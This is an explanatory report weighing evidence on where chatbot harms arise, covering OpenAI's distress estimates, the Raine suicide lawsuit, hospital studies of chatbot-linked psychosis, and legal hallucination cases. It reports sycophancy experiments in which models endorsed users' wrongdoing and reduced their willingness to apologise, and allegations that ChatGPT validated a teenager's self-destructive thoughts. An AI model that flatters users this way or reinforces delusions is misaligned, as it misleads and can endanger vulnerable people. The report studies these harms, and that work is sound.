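# Where chatbot harms arise: what usage studies, developer reports, lawsuits and incident databases show

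## The question and the records that bear on it

Chatbots built on large language models, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, answer users on almost any subject for as long as the user wants. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT every week and sent it more than 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. Some users, and some people around them, have been harmed in ways that involved what a chatbot wrote. Those who study, build and sue over these systems disagree about where most of that harm arises, and two cases show how different their starting points are.

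Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old in California, began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for help with schoolwork. He died by suicide in April 2025. His parents' complaint, *Raine v. OpenAI* (2025), alleges that over a few months and thousands of chats, ChatGPT became his closest confidant and validated his most self-destructive thoughts. The parents call his death "not a glitch or unforeseen edge case" but the predictable result of design choices. Besides assigning fault, they claim that the danger lay in the product's ordinary operation.

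The second case is a wrong answer about pensions, which caused no deaths and may have caused no losses. In 2026 the British consumer organisation Which? put 15 common questions about personal finance to the free versions of five AI tools. When the testers asked how to trace a lost pension, ChatGPT sent them to the Pensions Advisory Service, which no longer exists. Someone who relied on that answer would waste a few minutes, or might give up looking. According to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026), more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about money. That is only an upper limit on how many could get this wrong answer, because few of them are looking for a lost pension, and OpenAI told Which? that its own tests with search switched on gave different results. Still, if one in a thousand of them asked and were sent to the defunct service, that would be 200,000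 people a month, and hardly any of them would think of reporting it.

There are three competing views of where chatbot harms arise. The first is that serious harm happens only in rare situations, mostly crises, and ordinary use does little damage. The second is that most harm comes from everyday use, through errors and flattery that look trivial one at a time. The third is that harm clusters in a recognisable kind of use, which is personal, long and heavy. Adam Raine's death loosely fits all three, since it was a rare outcome that followed months of intimate conversation with a chatbot he had first used for homework. The answer therefore depends a good deal on what one counts and how.

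### Distress, response, injury

In this report, harm means a setback to someone's health, beliefs, decisions, relationships, money or rights to which a chatbot's output contributed. The output need not be the sole cause, but it is not enough that the person was using a chatbot at the time. Rare severe harm means a grave injury, such as a death or a psychotic episode, that follows a very small share of use. Diffuse harm means small damage spread over many people or conversations, with no single event that anyone would report.

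Much of the confusion in this field comes from failing to distinguish a user's distress, a chatbot's poor response to it, and an injury that results. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.15% of the users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 700 million weekly users, that is about a million people. This figure counts people in distress, whether or not the chatbot harmed them. Many may have been in distress before they opened the app, and the conversation may have helped some of them. OpenAI measured the chatbot's responses separately. On more than 1,000 deliberately hard test conversations about self-harm and suicide, its automated graders rated 91% of the updated model's answers acceptable, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI published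 no figure for injuries.

The two sides in the Raine case are arguing about all three of these. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that OpenAI told the court that Adam had described risk factors going back several years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that it did not cause his death. The first point concerns distress, the second the responses, and the third the injury. None of them settles the others, because a chatbot can recommend help 100 times and still fail badly the next time, and a person who was already suicidal can still be made worse.

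The same steps separate a wrong answer about money from a loss. In an earlier test, Which?'s *Can you trust AI?*, ChatGPT answered a question about investing a £25,000 annual allowance in an ISA, a British tax-free savings account, without correcting the allowance to £20,000. Such an answer can lose someone money only if they act on it. In a survey of 4,189 UK adults that Which? ran in September 2025, about one in six AI users said they always or often relied on AI for financial advice. This makes losses plausible but does not show that any occurred.

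### Per message, per user, per year

Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users that show a given feature in a stated period. For the same chatbot use, the figure can differ a thousandfold depending on which of these units is counted.

Suppose 10,000 people use a chatbot and each sends 25 messages a week, the per-user average calculated from the United Nations University figures. Suppose also that they send five messages per conversation, and that one message in 10,000 gets a damaging reply, with no more than one such reply in any conversation. Over 52 weeks, these people send 13 million messages and receive 1,300 damaging replies. Those replies could go to 1,300 different people once each, or to the same 50 people once every two weeks.

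| Unit | 1,300 users, once each | 50 users, 26 times each |
|---|---|---|
| Share of messages | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| Share of conversations | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| Share of users in an average week | 0.25% | 0.25% |
| Share of users in a year | 13% | 0.5% |

A developer who publishes the first row can truthfully call the problem extremely rare, while a critic using the left-hand column can as truthfully say that it reaches one user in eight every year. The first three rows are not enough to distinguish the two columns, although the left-hand column resembles the second view and the right-hand column the third. That requires following the same users over time.

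Real figures have the same gap in them. OpenAI estimates that possible signs of psychosis or mania appear in 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users, and signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT in 0.03% of messages and among 0.15% of weekly users. At 25 messages a week this implies three or four flagged messages for each flagged user in the first group and about five in the second, provided that OpenAI and the United Nations University count messages in the same way. So there is some bunching within a week. Whether next week's flagged users are the same people, the percentages do not reveal. (The corresponding pair for suicide, 0.05% of messages and 0.15% of users, does not allow even this sum, because the message figure includes implicit signs and the user figure only explicit ones.)

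"Where" is also ambiguous because researchers can classify a harm by the conversation's topic, its length, or the type of user. Adam Raine's death, for example, could be classified under conversations about suicide, which are a very small share of all use, under months-long exchanges with a confidant, or under teenage users. The choice of classification partly determines the answer.

### Adding up the harm

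A simple piece of accounting keeps these choices in view. Divide all use of chatbots into situations, in whatever way suits the question. Then

total harm = Σ (number of uses × probability of harm per use × severity of the harm),

where the sum runs over the situations. The total stays the same however one draws the boundaries, but the largest item in the sum does not, which is one reason why people who accept the same facts can disagree about where harm "mainly" arises. The middle term also has two parts, the chance that the response falls short and the chance that an injury follows if it does. Severity needs a common scale for a death and a wasted afternoon, and the choice of that scale is partly a moral one.

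The first term, exposure, is the number of people, conversations or messages in which a given harm could have occurred. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) take the idea from epidemiology in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They point out that a raw count of incidents does not separate how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems, and how often a given amount of use does harm. They therefore have analysts fill in a template before counting events, specifying the subjects, the opportunity for harm, the kind of event and the period.

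Their worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They count a response as bad if the chatbot encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. They estimate that there were about 4 million of these conversations in 2024, 2.4 million of them with a bad response, and 12 million in 2025, 4 million of them with a bad response. On these numbers, the failure rate fell from 60% to a third while the number of failures rose by two thirds, so it would be true both that chatbots are getting safer and that they are failing more people.

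The levels are less reliable than the direction. Mengesha and colleagues took their failure rates from OpenAI's results on difficult conversations, and OpenAI warns that error rates in its test sets, which it builds to provoke mistakes, do not represent average traffic. The 4 million figure is therefore probably too high, perhaps by a lot, and it counts responses rather than injuries. When the same researchers searched a public incident database for 2025, they found six individual cases of suicide, self-harm or suicidal thoughts. The gap between six and 4 million exists partly because a bad answer does not always cause an injury and partly because some injuries are never reported in a newspaper, but nobody knows how much each contributes.

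### Who keeps the records

Every record of chatbot harm suffers from selection bias, the distortion caused when some cases are more likely than others to be included. Different kinds of records have different biases and can help estimate different terms of the sum.

Usage studies come mostly from the developers, who hold the conversations. In a privacy-preserving analysis, models process and group the chats so that researchers see only summaries and counts. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes one that covered 1.5 million conversations. Usage studies sample conversations whether or not anything went wrong, so they are the best evidence on the number of uses. But they don't show what users did after the chat.

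Developers' safety reports start from the same traffic but look for particular dangers, using a classifier, a model that sorts conversations into categories, and including the cases it flags. These reports help estimate how many uses occur in risky situations and how likely a response is to fall short. Their quality depends on precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, and recall, the share of real cases that the classifier flags. Precision suffers when events are rare. If 100 in a million conversations are real cases, and a classifier catches 99 of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest, recall is 99%. But the classifier has flagged about 10,100 conversations, so precision is about 1%, and counting every flag as a real case would overstate prevalence about a hundredfold. OpenAI acknowledges the trade-off and accepts some false alarms to achieve useful recall, but it published neither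 precision nor recall alongside its estimates.

Incident databases are public collections of events in which, roughly, an AI system is reported to have directly or indirectly caused harm. The two best-known databases define an incident differently. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that the system "directly or indirectly leads to" injury, rights violations or other listed harms, according to the definition quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025). The AI Incident Database also includes alleged harms and near misses. Its contributors submit mostly news articles, which human editors review, while the OECD's monitor uses language models to sort clusters of news stories. By Mengesha and colleagues' count, the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents in 2026 and the OECD's monitor held 9,218. An event usually needs press coverage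 to be included, which favours dramatic events. The databases can give a minimum number of grave harms, but not a rate, because they don't measure how much the systems are used. As Ezell and colleagues observe, they also usually lack the sensitive material an investigator would need to establish a cause.

Lawsuits cover far fewer cases in more detail. Lawyers write a complaint from the family's account and whatever chat history survives, and a case enters the record when the injury is grave and someone is willing to sue. Complaints help show how severe the harm was and can show the order of events, but they are written to argue one side. OpenAI objected in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the Raines had quoted "selective portions" of their son's chats, and it filed the transcripts under seal. Chat logs that users or families give to researchers and reporters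 have similar strengths, but they are available only when someone kept the conversation and chose to share it.

Adding these records together is risky because they overlap. The Raines' suit was the first of its kind against OpenAI (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*). In a single week of October 2026, eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs brought new complaints against the company. But the eight state suits share counsel and long identical passages (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*), so they are far from eight independent findings. Adam Raine's death also has an entry in the AI Incident Database, whose editors filed OpenAI's statement about the lawsuit there as another report. A careless tally of complaints, database entries and press reports would count his death several times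 and would miss errors such as a wrong pension address.

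## The case that serious harm is confined to rare situations

TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* (2025) quotes a post in which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that most users "can keep a clear line between reality and fiction" but a small percentage cannot. When Elon Musk told people to keep their loved ones away from ChatGPT, Altman replied that almost a billion people use it and some of them "may be in very fragile ..." according to Futurism's *Going on the Record*. On this view, ordinary requests carry almost no danger, serious harm arises only in unusual conversations with people in crisis, and the remedy is to recognise those conversations and handle them better.

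The common uses of chatbots make it plausible that serious harm is confined to rare situations. Practical advice accounts for 28.1% of ChatGPT requests, writing for 21% and coding for 4.6%, according to OpenAI data reported by Rijo (2026) in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*. Tasks such as shortening a cover letter are very unlikely to cause serious harm. But these categories don't show whether the requests were harmless, and practical advice would include wrong answers about pensions.

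People who hold this view claim that serious harm is rare and falls mostly on people in crisis. They also claim that other chatbot use does little damage, but nearly all the evidence they offer concerns the first claim.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

The best-known evidence comes from OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week* converted two of the post's percentages into numbers of people, based on the roughly 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time. Gizmodo did the same for messages, using OpenAI's figure of about 18 billion a week. The table extends these calculations to all three categories.

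| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages | Messages per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% | 1.8 million |
| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit signs of planning or intent) | 1.2 million | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent) | 9 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% | 5.4 million |

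OpenAI notes that the categories overlap, since the same person can show signs of both suicidal intent and attachment, so adding them up to about three million people would count some people more than once. The two suicide figures are based on different definitions, so dividing one by the other would not give a meaningful ratio.

These figures count signs of distress or dependence, not injuries, so they set neither an upper nor a lower limit on the number of people ChatGPT harmed. For example, someone who followed bad advice about a medicine would not appear in any of the three rows.

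OpenAI called the conversations "extremely rare" and warned that its estimates could change materially as its definitions, methods and users changed. Its later work has focused on the quality of the replies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) presents realistic test conversations, developed with more than 80 mental health experts, for judging how models respond. By then, the company reported more than one billion weekly users. If the 2025 rates still held, 700,000 people a week would show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 1.5 million would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. But the rates may have changed as the user base grew by a quarter.

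### Why a good classifier can be mostly wrong

The low precision that comes with rare events matters a good deal at the rates OpenAI reported.

Suppose that 0.07% of users really do show signs of psychosis or mania in a given week. Suppose also that a classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else (its false-positive rate). Among a million users:

- 700 are real cases, and the classifier flags 630 of them;
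- 999,300 are not, and it flags about 999 of those;
- it therefore flags about 1,629 people, or 0.16% of users, and only 630 of the 1,629 are real cases.

About 39% of the users the classifier flags are true cases. A company that published the raw share of flagged users would report more than twice the true rate, even though its classifier correctly identified 99.9% of healthy users.

The calculation can also run backwards, from the share flagged to the true share:

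true share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) ÷ (recall − false-positive rate).

OpenAI did not explain in its post whether 0.07% was a raw count of flags or had already been corrected for errors. If it was raw, and the classifier caught 90% of real cases, a false-positive rate of 0.01% would put the true share at 0.067%, close to the published figure. A false-positive rate of 0.05% would put it at 0.022%, about a third as much. If the classifier wrongly flagged 0.01% and caught only half of the real cases, the true share would be 0.12%. The true number of people could therefore plausibly be several times smaller than 560,000 or nearly twice as large, depending on error rates too small to notice in casual testing.

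False flags also make it harder to tell which users are at risk. If a classifier reads messages one by one and wrongly flags one harmless message in 25,000, someone who sends 25 messages a week has a 0.1% chance of a false flag that week, and someone who sends 500 has about a 2% chance. Unless the developer corrects for this, heavy users will look more troubled than light users even if they are not.

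### Compared with distress in the general population

OpenAI introduced its estimates by saying that emotional distress exists in all human societies, so a chatbot with enough users will inevitably have some who are distressed. That is surely right, but it is harder to tell whether ChatGPT's users show more distress than one would expect.

In recent years the US government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health has found that about 5% of adults seriously considered suicide in the previous year and that between 1 and 2% made a plan. Those percentages are much larger than OpenAI's 0.15%, but they cover a year and OpenAI's estimate covers a week, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT users are unusually untroubled.

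If 1.5% of adults make a plan in a given year and each is in that state for only one week, about 0.03% of adults would be in it during an average week, and OpenAI's weekly figure of 0.15% would look alarmingly high. If they all stayed in it the whole year, the weekly share would be 1.5% and OpenAI's figure would look low. Converting OpenAI's weekly figure to a yearly one is just as uncertain. The yearly share could be anything from 0.15% to 7.8%, depending on how often the same users return to the subject.

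The two measurements also use different methods. Survey staff ask every participant directly, whereas a classifier can find only what people choose to type. The survey covers American adults, while ChatGPT's users live all over the world and include teenagers.

The comparison is slightly better for psychosis, because a common estimate is that about 0.4% of people have a psychotic illness at any given time. OpenAI's 0.07% is well below that, even though it also covers mania. Plenty of people with psychosis presumably don't use ChatGPT, or use it without revealing any symptoms. So OpenAI's figure gives no sign of an epidemic, but it can't rule out a smaller effect, since a few thousand people whom a chatbot had made worse would be hard to detect among the hundreds of thousands who were already ill.

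### How well the chatbot responds

If the danger lies in a small set of conversations, a developer can reduce it by improving the replies there. OpenAI reported large improvements on three measures. Clinicians compared the updated GPT‑5 with the older GPT‑4o, automated graders compared it with the August 2025 version of GPT‑5, and OpenAI estimated how much replies in real traffic had improved since August.

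| Area | Undesired replies, by clinicians' judgment | Replies that passed the automated test | Faulty replies in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% fewer (677 replies) | 27% before, 92% after | 65% fewer |
| Self-harm and suicide | 52% fewer (630 replies) | 77% before, 91% after | 65% fewer |
| Emotional reliance | 42% fewer (507 replies) | 50% before, 97% after | about 80% fewer |

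The jump from 27% to 92% is the least informative result here. In an addendum to GPT‑5's system card, the technical document that accompanies a model, OpenAI explained that it built the new tests on emotional reliance and mental health around cases where its existing models did not yet give ideal answers. A model will score badly on questions chosen because it answers them badly, and almost any successor will look good by comparison. The clinicians' percentages are smaller and more believable, though they also come from deliberately difficult conversations.

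Pairs of clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71 to 77% of the time. How much better than chance that is depends on the share of replies that were desirable. If half were, clinicians guessing at random would agree 50% of the time, so their actual agreement was about halfway between chance and unanimity. If 80% were, clinicians who guessed in that proportion would agree 68% of the time, and 71% would be hardly better than chance. This casts some doubt on how precisely anyone can measure "undesired" replies. It doesn't bear directly on the 0.07% figure, because the clinicians were judging the model's replies, not whether a user was psychotic. OpenAI reported no rate of agreement for judgments about psychosis.

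An outside evaluation supports the claim of improvement. In August 2026 the research organisation Transluce reported on more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 versions of AI models and 157 invented users. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2 to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69 to 82% for GPT‑4o and two other older models. Newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. Many of the invented users were designed as difficult cases, so these rates don't show how often models fail in ordinary use. Transluce also tested the older models through the developer interface rather than the apps that most people had used.

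One of Transluce's findings suggests that danger is not confined to recognisable crises. Many of the remaining failures occurred when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for instance by helping with a story about suicide when details suggested that the user was writing about themselves. Asking for help with a story is an ordinary use of a chatbot, and a developer who looks only for open crises could easily miss such a request.

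### What psychiatrists find in their clinics

Some of the best support for this view comes from doctors with no commercial stake in chatbots. John Torous, a psychiatrist who directs digital psychiatry at a Harvard teaching hospital, read news stories about "AI psychosis" and expected a wave of patients. "But the wave never came," the Harvard Gazette (2026) wrote. Torous said what he and his colleagues were seeing in emergency departments and outpatient clinics seemed very different from the press accounts.

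Karthik Sarma, a psychiatry resident at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), thinks many of these stories may reverse cause and effect. In UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* (2026), he describes a patient with bipolar disorder who takes many showers during manic episodes. The showers are an early sign of the mania, and heavy chatbot use may be one too. He says a chatbot might also bring forward or worsen an episode that was coming anyway. He thinks a chatbot is unlikely to trigger psychosis in someone with no underlying vulnerability, but adds that nobody knows for sure. His UCSF colleague Joseph Pierre, quoted in *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes*, agrees that troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental health problems, but says there is evidence that they can also occur in people without them.

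Two groups of researchers have looked for such patients in hospital records. The abstract of *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* describes how clinicians at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, who had noticed more patients with delusions about AI, searched the records for words such as "ChatGPT". Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) summarises the results, which appeared in October 2026. Of 215,712 people who received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026, the researchers classified 28, or 0.013%, as having psychosis linked to chatbot use. The chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 64% of these cases and was the object of the delusion in 21%. It rarely set off new symptoms. Another 28 patients had delusions about AI but showed no evidence of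 having used it.

The Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleagues screened nearly 54,000 patient records, according to Fortune (2026). They searched for mentions of chatbots, including misspellings such as "ChatGBT", and found 181 notes about 126 patients, PsyPost reports. Two of the researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients for whom chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences. In 32 cases, however, chatbots had eased a patient's loneliness.

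Thirty-eight in 54,000 is about 0.07%, five times the Vanderbilt rate, but the Danish team counted self-harm, eating disorders and obsessive-compulsive symptoms as well as psychosis. Only 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions, about 0.02% of the 54,000, which is close to the Vanderbilt rate.

In Aarhus University's *New research: AI chatbots may worsen mental illness*, Østergaard said that his study had found only "the tip of the iceberg", because it could include only the cases that staff had written down. Such records do miss cases, since a doctor who never asks about chatbots will seldom record one, and a person who never sees a doctor has no notes to search. Yet even if the Vanderbilt clinicians had recorded only one case in ten, the true share would be about 0.13% of a group that had already sought mental health care, so chatbot-linked psychosis could still be rare despite a large undercount.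 Neither study can establish how often chatbots cause the illness. The Danish researchers acknowledged this about their study, and the Vanderbilt team classified its cases with a rating system that has not been clinically validated.

For *In Search Of AI Psychosis* (2025), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander tried to include people whom clinics miss by surveying his blog's readers. Without telling them the subject beforehand, he asked whether they or anyone close to them had shown signs of AI psychosis. He defined "close" as their families, co-workers and 100 closest friends, and assumed that this came to about 150 people per reader, including the reader. The 4,156 respondents therefore covered about 623,000 people and reported 77 cases, or about one in 8,000, which he rounded to one in 10,000 a year. As a check, he asked the same respondents how many people close to them were identical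 twins or were named Michael, and got nearly the right rates for both.

Of the 60 clearly described cases that resembled psychosis, 19 involved people with an earlier psychotic illness and 19 involved people with other risk factors, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories. Another 16 people had become eccentric but not psychotic. Only six had become fully psychotic with no known warning signs, which led Alexander to a strict estimate of one in 100,000 a year. Six second-hand reports are weak evidence for any rate, and friends may not know someone's psychiatric history. Still, the breakdown is fairly similar to Vanderbilt's, where most cases also involved symptoms that predated chatbot use.

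Alexander suggests that in some people one delusion may lead to another, because a thrilling belief keeps them awake and lack of sleep further disrupts their thinking. On this account, a chatbot that repeats an odd idea back in a slightly stronger form could start this cycle in such a person, while most users would get a little carried away but still sleep.

### A small share of a very large number

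Critics responded to OpenAI's percentages by pointing to the number of people they represent. Jason Nagata, who studies young adults' use of technology at UCSF, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that with hundreds of millions of users, 0.07% "can be quite a few people." Defenders can correctly answer that any group of 800 million people would include many in distress, and that fewer must be harmed than are distressed, but this doesn't make the harm negligible. If Alexander's strict estimate of one in 100,000 applied to 800 million people, it would mean 8,000 new cases of psychosis every year. About one person in 4,000 or 5,000 develops psychosis in an ordinary year, so chatbots would be adding about a twentieth to the usual number of cases. Such cases would be rare, but they would still be a serious public health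 problem.

Another objection is that OpenAI defined the categories, built the classifiers and decided what to publish. In *About Chatbot Psychosis*, Raicu cites a warning from Steven Adler, who led safety projects at the company until late 2024, that AI companies tend to share whatever suggests that mental health problems are under control. Raicu adds that OpenAI advertised its 65 to 80% reduction in faulty replies in the subtitle of its post. In the company's favour, more than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and a firm that cared only about appearances would be unlikely to release a figure of more than a million suicidal users a week. But clinicians' advice on good replies does not replace an independent check of the classifier. OpenAI could settle much of this by letting outside researchers label a random sample of conversations and publish the classifier's precision and recall.

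Even if the numbers are right, the people at risk probably can't be identified in advance. In the Vanderbilt study, 61% of the patients with chatbot-linked psychosis were in their first episode. A year earlier, many of them would have seen themselves as ordinary users, and a classifier would have labelled them that way too. The chatbot's behaviour matters as well. Twenty-four of the 28 cases came after the May 2024 release of GPT‑4o, a model known for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. The timing proves little, since the later period makes up more than half of the study and chatbot use grew enormously during it. But if sycophancy did contribute, part of the cause was a tendency present in all the model's conversations, including routine ones.

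Sarma describes a colleague's patient who worries about her health. She tells ChatGPT about an ache and receives a sensible, reassuring answer, with advice on when to call a doctor. She then asks again, up to 20 times a day. Each reply is appropriate, but Sarma thinks that together they could be making her anxiety worse. A search for crises would miss her because no single message would count as an emergency, and she does not clearly fit any of OpenAI's three categories.

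Altman seems only partly convinced that chatbot use is otherwise harmless. Fortune (2025) reports that in a September 2025 interview with Tucker Carlson, he was most unsettled by the almost imperceptible change in a culture when millions of people talk to the same system every day. One of his examples was ChatGPT's frequent use of em dashes.

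## The case that most harm comes from everyday use

Altman's unease about slow changes in a whole culture is close to the second view, which is that chatbots do most of their damage in conversations that seem ordinary. A chatbot takes the user's side in a quarrel, or states a wrong fact with confidence. A user pastes in a document full of personal details, or hands over a task they would have learned from doing. Each of these does little harm, but they happen so often that the total, in the sum set out earlier, could be large.

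Wang and Kantarcioglu (2025), in *Ask ChatGPT*, support this case by reviewing the dangers to everyday users, meaning people with no malicious intent who want help with matters such as education, business or health. These dangers include false answers, bias, flattery, overreliance, isolation and loss of privacy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* that flattery endangers the general public and is more than a "niche risk". Neither paper compares the total harm from everyday use with the harm done in crises, so the claim that *most* harm comes from everyday use goes further than either. Supporting it would also require evidence of how often small harms happen.

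The evidence is weakest for harm from lost practice. Wang and Kantarcioglu cite studies in which people who used AI tools more often did worse on critical thinking, but this may be because people who dislike effortful thinking use the tools more. They also cite work suggesting that AI can raise output in the short term while impairing learning. That is plausible, but conversation records would not reveal it, because a student could get a correct solution from a chatbot and fail an exam on the same material months later.

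### Experiments on flattery

The strongest evidence concerns sycophancy. In a paper in *Science*, Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 general requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto a document. On the general requests, human advisers had endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models endorsed it much more often.

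The Decoder, a technology news site, describes one of the Reddit posts. Someone had hung their rubbish on a tree in a park without bins and asked whether that was all right. The most popular human reply was that visitors to such a park should take their rubbish home. GPT‑4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

The paper's headline finding, that models affirmed users "49% more often than humans", appears to be an average of three results in percentage points rather than a relative increase: a gap of 48 points on the general requests, and endorsement rates of 51% on the Reddit posts and 47% on the harmful acts. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the general requests. The researchers kept only Reddit posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, which made the human rate zero by design. The 51% is therefore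 how often models sided with people the forum had condemned, and it doesn't measure how often models misjudge disputes in general. GPT‑4o is also several generations old, and current models may have quite different rates.

A high rate of endorsement does not by itself show harm, so Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants to test how it affects people. They registered their analysis plans in advance. In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for instance by apologising.

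| Experiment | Participants | Rise in feeling "in the right" | Fall in willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply in a warm or a neutral style | 804 | 2.04 points (62%) | 1.45 points (28%) |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | 1.53 points (43%) | 1.03 points (21%) |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | 1.04 points (25%) | 0.49 points (10%) |

The differences are between people who received endorsing replies and people who received critical ones. An exploratory analysis of the letters participants wrote to the other person showed a difference in the same direction, with 75% apologising or admitting fault after critical replies, compared with 50% after endorsing ones. A warm tone did not significantly change these effects. Participants trusted a reply less when they believed an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

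The effect is smallest in the most realistic setting, the live chats, where participants' willingness to repair the relationship was about 4.5 out of 7 with the endorsing chatbot and about 5 with the critical one. That difference is small, but it is a fair amount for a single conversation about a quarrel the participant had already had time to think over.

Because the experiments had no neutral condition, it is also unclear whether endorsement made people stubborn, criticism made them more conciliatory than they would have been on their own, or both. If only criticism had an effect, flattered users missed a benefit but were no worse than when they started. Cheng and colleagues explain that participants often read supposedly neutral replies as mild approval, which would make a neutral condition hard to build. But a group that received no reply would have helped separate the two effects.

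The evidence for the "dependence" in the paper's title is thinner. Participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality and were about 13% more willing to return to the same source with similar questions. They stated that intention after one exchange, which is well short of what most people mean by dependence. But the results suggest a commercial problem, because a company that trains its models to please users, or counts return visits as success, will tend to reward flattery.

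Who was affected matters most to the dispute between the first two views. The 2025 preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, concluded that "anyone" can be susceptible, and the version in *Science* softened this to "almost anyone". The effects held after the researchers accounted for age, sex, personality and attitudes to AI, although people who saw the adviser as objective were swayed more. This doesn't show that every participant was affected, because an average drop of half a point could mean that everyone became slightly less willing to apologise or that one person in six dropped by three points. Still, the participants were ordinary adults who weren't selected for being in crisis, and a safety system that looks for crises would have flagged few, if any, of their conversations.

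### Errors that someone checks

Wrong answers are a more familiar danger than flattery, and people are often inclined to believe them. In the Which? survey mentioned earlier, about half of AI users trusted the information they received to a great or reasonable extent, as did two thirds of frequent users. One in five always or often relied on AI for medical matters, and just over one in ten for legal ones. Judging the danger also requires knowing how often ordinary answers are wrong. The mistakes about pensions and tax-free savings show that such errors occur, but the testers chose the questions, so the results cannot give an error rate for the questions people really ask.

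Most wrong answers leave no trace because nobody checks them. Courts are an exception because the opposing side and the judge may look up any case a lawyer cites, and they won't find one that a chatbot invented. *AI Hallucination Cases*, by the legal scholar Damien Charlotin, collects court decisions that deal mostly with fake citations but also with other AI-generated arguments.

Willison (2025), a software developer, reported that the database held 116 cases from 12 countries in May 2025. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) listed 1,545 by 4 June 2026, a thirteenfold increase in little more than a year, or almost four new entries a day. Some of the growth must come from wider use of chatbots, and some probably comes from judges who have learned what to look for and from readers who send Charlotin cases he had missed. The count doesn't show how much each cause contributed,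 or whether a given filing is more likely to contain invented material than it was a year earlier.

The 1,545 court decisions are a tiny number compared with the many millions of cases that courts handle every year. That number also severely undercounts the errors, because it leaves out every invented citation that a lawyer caught before filing, that the other side missed, or that a judge ignored. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues, who found that specialist legal research tools gave false or misleading answers 17 to 33% of the time. These tools search for real documents before they answer, which should make them more reliable than a chatbot that answers without searching. The researchers used test questions, so the rate may differ in everyday legal work, and the tools may have improved since. But if even a small fraction of lawyers'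 queries went wrong, there would be far more errors than court decisions about them.

The database therefore supports the second view indirectly. Drafting documents is among the most common uses of chatbots, and in law, where sceptical readers check the documents afterwards, they find many errors. When a tenant emails a landlord and cites a rule that a chatbot invented, no such reader checks the email. The landlord may give in, or the tenant may lose an argument that a real rule would have won, and nobody will record the error either way. Court cases can't show how often this happens or how much harm it does, because tenants' emails may contain fewer errors than legal briefs, and far less usually depends on them.

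### What people give away

Careless disclosure leaves more evidence, because the private details are in the conversation itself. In August 2025, for *Chatbot Confessions*, Mollaeefar, Van Landuyt and colleagues collected ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Google Gemini conversations that users had shared by link and search engines had then listed publicly. They removed the chatbots' replies and used a language model to search the users' messages for private information. It flagged 8,131 of 100,342 conversations, or 8%. About half of the flagged conversations contained something that identified the user, and 40% contained a location. Financial details, health information, and passwords or access codes each appeared in 3 or 4%.

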